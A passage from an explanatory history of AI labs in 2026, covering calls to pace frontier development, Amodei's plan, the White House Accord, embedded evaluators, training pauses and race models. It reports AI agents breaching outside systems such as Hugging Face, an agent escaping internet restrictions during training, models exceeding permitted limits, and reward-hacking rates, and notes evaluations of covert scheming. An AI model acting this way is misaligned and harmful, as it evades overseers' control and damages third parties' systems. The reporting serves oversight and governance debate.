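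In this case, leaving seems to have made speaking out more effective, but only because Hubinger had stayed at Anthropic and felt free to criticise it. Employees of several labs had also put their names to *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter had chosen to remain anonymous.

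## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the White House Accord

By the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests. AI was also doing a growing share of AI research, so models might soon improve faster than people could check them.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among them. The signatories asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison, including Dario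 Amodei, Jack Clark, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to a newspaper report quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter's signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the letter as a request to prepare for a later slowdown and as proof that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon. In 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability but didn't explain how to measure or enforce it. The signatories ask for the tools to do both, which is useful, but signing the letter didn't require a company to change its plans.

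The government could already delay some releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But a lab may still be able to use a model it can't sell to help build the next one, which was the signatories' main worry.

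### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that companies had done so, not stopping training.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

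Amodei also defended his refusal to support a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a serious way, so pausing to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would be far more useful now. This is a fair point about safety research, but the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" also called for time to set up regulators and auditors. Governments could have started that work however weak the models were, and Amodei's new plan is weaker because they didn't.

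Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the lab follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
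3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, while evaluators work for a nonprofit or consultancy that the lab has invited in.

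For the second step, Amodei thought regulation of every American frontier lab would work best, since it would also cover unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to voluntarily begin setting standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that he wanted an antitrust waiver for this cooperation. It also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

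Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei made slowing development depend on other companies and governments, and Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the evaluator promise credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and managerial freedom, whereas the other two steps would bind Anthropic's competitors too. This is a good way to divide the plan, but OpenAI copied the promise within hours, so the promise does little to show which labs are sincere. The terms that each lab later gave its evaluators are better evidence.

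### How rivals and governments replied

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added, "we will do the same." Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs.

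Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

President Trump rejected the idea. Within three days of the essay he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis in his essay, because he wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted China's supply of advanced chips.

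On September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush start-ups and protect established labs.

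A shared limit on progress could preserve the leading labs' positions, which would benefit Anthropic. But Musk also supported the call, and his company was trying to catch up. A requirement for embedded evaluators does not keep new competitors out if it applies only to frontier labs.

Il Foglio questions whether a global agreement is needed to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test. It would rather have secure test environments, quick incident reporting and full liability for negligent releases. Better containment would have been the obvious remedy for the Hugging Face attack. Liability for releases is less useful against Amodei's other fear, since a lab could lose control of a model it had never released.

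### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two equally good labs must each choose to wait or race. Winning is worth 10 to a lab. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both wait, 30% if one races and 40% if both do. The table gives one lab's average result, depending on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

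| Cost of a catastrophe to the lab | Both wait | Only this lab races | Only its rival races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 40 | 1 | −2 | −12 | −11 |
| 60 | −1 | −8 | −18 | −19 |

If a catastrophe would reduce a lab's payoff by 20, the lab does better to race whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get −3, when both could have had 3 by waiting. If the reduction is 40, the lab does better to wait if its rival waits and to race if its rival races. If it is 60, the lab does better to wait even if its rival races.

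An executive who fears extinction should rate the harm from a catastrophe as very high. If the harm is rated 40, distrust keeps the labs racing, and an inspector who could show each lab that the other was waiting would let both stop. This is the best argument for embedded evaluators. They would help much less if the harm were rated 20, because a lab would then gain by racing even if it knew its rival was waiting.

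A larger prize also favors racing. If winning is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth −40, racing is again the better choice in every case. According to The New Indian Express, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will therefore be hard to persuade.

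The preprint also covers unequal competitors, where the leader may pause while the one behind sprints to catch up. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes China would do this, and that this is why he wants to keep chips from it. In the preprint's model, however, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

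In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that nobody can coordinate to limit the danger from AI. She notes that four of the people in the AI race call the technology a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it, their position is closer to the lower rows of the table, and they should be able to reach an agreement that greedier competitors could not.

They would still have to agree on what to limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to a pause. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From the outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering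 users' questions. Evaluators inside a lab could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them to its labs too.

American competition law is another obstacle, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification, and judge most others by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. It calls a coordinated pause a hard case. Two labs that agree not to improve their products are limiting competition between them, and safety is not obviously a benefit for competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price.

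In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of antitrust law may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. He thinks antitrust policy could allow such cooperation without giving up its main principles. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

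The antitrust risk is real, but it is a weaker excuse for not slowing down than it seems. Rivals can legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and obeying that law would not make them a cartel. The Sherman Act also allows a company to slow down on its own.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that same day ordered federal agencies to use it, so the name does not mean that the accord covers only AI beyond human ability.

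A company that trains and releases frontier models should take four steps under the accord:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
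4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors could approve very different safeguards.

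Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. According to the text, the government might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord still improves on the 2023 White House commitments in some ways. The signatories promised to monitor models during training, which matters because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. They also named the people inside each company who must act on a bad report. Musk has never had a board committee able to overrule him on safety at xAI, so carrying this out would be a real change for him.

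The accord does nothing to slow AI down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord kept only the outside checks from Amodei's plan, and a company could satisfy that part by hiring an auditor for a short visit. Amodei signed the accord seventeen days after publishing his essay, even though it left out the essay's main demand. He may well have thought a weak agreement that included Meta and xAI was better than none.

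### What access the evaluators got

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. Accenture does not meet that standard because of the joint group. Tom's Guide also reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so The American Conservative goes too far in claiming that Anthropic was paying Accenture that amount.

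METR was a more convincing choice because it takes no money from AI companies. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

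Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's final terms with METR were less restrictive than that suggests. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

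Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. That is a poor arrangement for such a serious danger, although there are good reasons to keep some details about weapons secret. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

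In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators depend on staff speaking frankly, which even a justified dismissal could discourage.

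On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. They can examine unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

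Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against false rumours but makes it harder for an employee to reveal a problem that left no written trace.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but concludes the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He is probably right that the terms are a retreat. A four-month project with a fixed list of questions can produce excellent research, but Amodei had asked for evaluators who would stay and could look into whatever worried them. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will follow the pilot with fuller access.

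The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into the AI labs, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. The commission can legally require the labs to hand over documents, while every evaluator still relies on the labs' consent.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their work in 2026 even though they had no agreement with each other.

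| Announced | Lab | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
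| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the earlier and longer stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and reward, often giving it tools to act with. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

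OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India, it came after an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. On September 28 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

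These decisions weaken the claim that no lab can stop alone. OpenAI halted valuable work three weeks after it began releasing its new flagship model, with Anthropic close behind. But the summer and September pauses were mostly for repairs. A company that can't keep its agents away from other people's computers faces lawsuits and government inquiries, so it has a commercial as well as a moral reason to stop.

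Anthropic's November delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, reports that the company wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied in January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. These steps went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect a month earlier, when it ruled out slowing down alone.

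Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and claiming first place for the last of them on an index of coding ability. Parekh (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. The sacrifice may turn out to be smaller than Amodei expected, though he could not have counted on investors' reaction.

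### The proposed speed limit

Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI more generally and set a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement. Amodei thinks no company should attempt that.

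His proposed speed limit is a waiting period after a lab trains a new model, during which the lab could study the model but not use it to build the next one. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it may use the model for safety research but not for research that makes future AI more capable.

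Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six such waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, so the law might provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

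Even the longer figures are probably too high. A lab could keep using its previous model for research during each wait, so progress would slow but not stop. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and when it has finished training them. A law would need to define both precisely, and someone inside the lab would have to check compliance.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had explained how to make AI trustworthy but not how to do the same for the officials who would control it, and he feared that the leading labs would write the rules. Amodei's plan contains a partial answer, because he wants states to stay free to set stricter rules than a federal law in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, so a company seeking regulation that favors it would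 be unlikely to choose them.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, his disagreement with people who want to stop is mostly about whether China would cooperate; if not, even a perfect agreement with China would leave them divided over whether AI is safe enough to keep building.

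## What the labs and statements have in common, and where they differ

Amodei now wants the labs to slow down together, but he and the other founders in this history have usually responded to disagreement by starting another lab. Semiconductor engineers did the same in 1957, when eight of them left the physicist William Shockley's company because they were unhappy with how he ran it, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of the eight later left to found Intel.

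### How a disagreement becomes a company

*Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) presents a theory of companies founded by people who left another firm in the same industry, which economists call spinoffs. In their theory, colleagues privately judge which strategy is best for their firm, and can disagree. Someone who can't persuade the others leaves if she expects to gain more from following her own strategy than it costs to found a company.

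Suppose an executive expects her plan to produce a company worth $1 billion and that she would own a fifth of it. Staying in her job is worth $50 million to her, so she leaves if she values the money, effort and risk of founding the company at less than $150 million. Her boss thinks the same company would be worth only $200 million. Her fifth would then be worth $40 million, less than her job. He therefore rejects the plan and thinks she is foolish to leave, but both are acting sensibly on their own estimates.

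The lasting differences between their estimates are harder to explain than they seem. Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, pointed out that rational people who talk to each other should not disagree. If two colleagues start from the same assumptions and trust each other's reports, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust until they agree. Lasting disagreement requires something else, such as different starting assumptions, different aims or distrust. At OpenAI, Amodei and Sutskever both came to doubt what Altman told them, so more talking was unlikely to bring their judgements together. That may be why complaints about candour and about safety so often appeared together.

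Anthropic fits the theory best. Its founders had argued with OpenAI's other leaders for years, and Amodei left after OpenAI rejected his conditions for staying. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) also fits, because Sutskever tried to change OpenAI's leadership, failed, and then founded a company with a different strategy.

xAI fits only in part. Musk lost his argument over control of OpenAI by early 2018 but waited five years to found a rival. By then ChatGPT had raised the likely gain from owning a lab, and few people can afford to start one as easily as Musk. Most of OpenAI's founders objected to a company they had never worked for. Murati has not described a dispute over strategy, so opportunity may explain Thinking Machines Lab better than disagreement does.

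If founding a company becomes easier, people will leave over smaller disagreements. Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in their first round in 2021, while Murati raised $2 billion in 2025 before she had a product, so a new lab is weaker evidence of a serious disagreement than it was in 2021. Leaving the new lab is easy too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said the role was affecting her health, and The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

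### How many neolabs began over safety

*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Fewer than 35% of them, at most ten, had released a commercial product. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. The totals differ partly because they cover different periods, and there is no agreed definition of a neolab.

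Safety seems to be an unusual reason to start a neolab. Recent coverage describes the aims of at least ten, and only SSI's founders made safety the company's main purpose. Thinking Machines lists it among several commitments. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* gives a more common motive, the belief among many leading researchers that today's language models have hit a dead end. Other neolabs aim to automate science or help people work together. These labs are among the best known, and nobody appears to have counted how many neolabs overall give safety or governance as a founding reason, so a full count might look different.

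Singh presents safety as a theme of the neolabs, but besides SSI, her examples of safety research are Conjecture, which is older than this wave, and a nonprofit institute. Radical Ventures lists disputes over speed and safety among the causes of the wave, but adds that founders can use a new company either to put safety research first or to speed up AI development.

Ineffable Intelligence is a typical example of a lab founded for technical reasons. David Silver left Google DeepMind to run it, and he wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, the method he is known for. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six had worked with Silver at DeepMind, but doesn't mention any dispute about safety there.

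Unlike the breakaway labs that were started to make AI safer, Recursive Superintelligence aims to speed up AI development. Its founders, who include former researchers from Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI, want to build AI that improves itself in an open-ended loop, a goal that Amodei thinks no company should pursue. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion when it had no product and fewer than 30 employees.

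Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman to build a friendly personal chatbot called Pi, not to protest about safety at Google. He made the company a public benefit corporation, and he signed the extinction statement and the White House commitments. In March 2024 he, Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Microsoft had made a similar offer to take in OpenAI's staff four months earlier. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, but that status did little to preserve its stated purpose once most of the staff had left.

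Many neolabs also rely on the companies their founders left. Alphabet's investment arm co-led Recursive's funding round, and Ineffable runs on Google's computers. These labs compete with Google for researchers, but Google will profit if they succeed.

### A model of a race between labs

Anthropic's founders argued that a careful lab at the frontier would make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that gives reasons to doubt this.

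In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

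Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they take every precaution.

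With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. All three choose 1/3, and the risk rises to 67%.

Knowing more makes the outcome worse in this example:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% |
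| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 75% |

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is 1 point ahead takes every precaution. Anthropic's current policy of holding back only if it has a significant lead follows the same logic. The result also complicates the work of embedded evaluators, who can build trust by confirming that a lab follows its safety rules but might make a rival hurry if they publish how capable the lab's unreleased models are.

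More teams don't always increase the risk. When skill matters much more (*µ* = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

### Whether a careful lab makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, so a new lab in their model is just as willing to cut corners on safety as the others. Anthropic's founders would reject that assumption first, and it is easy to change. If a third team that never lets its safety level fall below 0.9 joins the two-team race with a 50% risk of disaster, it wins only about 6% of the time because its precautions slow it down. The other two teams respond to the extra competition by lowering their safety slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47, and the risk of disaster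 stays at about 50%.

A careful newcomer is therefore no better than no newcomer, though much better than an ordinary one, which would have raised the risk to 67%. It reduces the risk only if it is far ahead. With a head start of 0.9, almost the whole range of ability in the example, it would win about 60% of the time and cut the risk to 35%. This supports the founders' view that a careful lab must be at the frontier to do much good. But being that far ahead also means building the most powerful models sooner than anyone else, and other labs might then copy them.

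People who argue for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer, also reject the assumption that precautions always slow a lab down. If customers will pay more for a model that doesn't leak their data or cheat on its tasks, safety work can help a lab win. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two countries and allows the conflict between safety and performance to vary in severity. That conflict may well be mild for everyday reliability. It is probably much more severe for the rare catastrophes Amodei fears most, because customers can't tell whether a lab has prevented one.

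The model also ends with a single winner, and each team has to slow down to make its own AI safer. Real labs release many AI systems, learn from accidents and copy one another's published research. If Anthropic discovers an easy way to detect a deceptive system, OpenAI can use it without slowing down. This is the strongest argument for a careful lab because it doesn't require the lab to win, though outside researchers with enough access to AI systems might find the same method.

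Enmity can also change. At *e* = 0.5, the two-team race in which nobody knows anyone's capability has no risk, because neither team gains enough from winning to cut corners on safety. Google's stake in Anthropic should lower Google's enmity a little, since Google would share in Anthropic's success. The bitterness between Altman and Amodei raises enmity, and breakaway labs are especially likely to create such bitterness because their founders usually leave after a quarrel.

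In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This understates the danger of a crowded industry, because in reality a lab in fifth place could also lose control of a dangerous AI agent. However, most neolabs are not yet close enough to the frontier to count as extra teams. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives April 2031 as the median forecast for SSI's first frontier model, the earliest date among the six neolabs it covers. The forecasts are rough guesses, and the range for SSI runs from November 2027 to July 2039.

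The evidence for a race to the top is mixed, because labs seem to copy one another's excuses for weakening safety commitments as readily as their precautions. Other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. By the summer of 2026, reviewers had concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

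Anthropic is developing AI quickly, so its own pace isn't slowing the race. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### How breakaway labs compare with their parents

The most direct comparison between breakaway labs and the companies they left is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, published in July, the institute used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used 37 indicators, which they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged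 their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both of which got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI received an F with 0.65 points, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The index does not cover SSI or Thinking Machines.

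Of the two labs founded by former OpenAI leaders, Anthropic scored 0.38 points above OpenAI, less than half a letter grade, and xAI scored 1.63 points below it. OpenAI narrowly outscored DeepMind, the lab it was meant to counter. These are too few cases to draw a rule from, but founding a lab as a safer alternative clearly doesn't guarantee that it will be safer.

No company got more than a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers, and they couldn't tell who at DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. They praised Anthropic's transparency but asked it to restore its promise to pause. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

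One objection is that the institute isn't neutral. It organised the pause letter and called for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its reviewers, Stuart Russell, helped with that letter. A company that thinks it would be a mistake to pause alone will lose marks. The institute's ties to the companies are less of a problem than they look, because they don't consistently match the results. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which came first, but Musk's foundation was a major donor, and his company xAI failed.

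The method also favours companies that disclose a lot. Only five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered the survey, according to Fortune (2025). The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed that Anthropic was better than OpenAI or whether one or two of them determined the ranking. A gap of 0.38 could easily be within the range of their disagreement, but one of 1.63 is much less likely to be.

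A more serious problem is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered outside systems. OpenAI's best result was in risk assessment, where it ranked first of the nine companies. An incident five weeks after the cutoff, in which OpenAI's tests caused harm, might have changed the reviewers' minds.

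The index mainly covers what companies do, although its evidence includes some results from tests of their models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker devoted to models' behaviour, which Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's latest models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer Gemini models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document.

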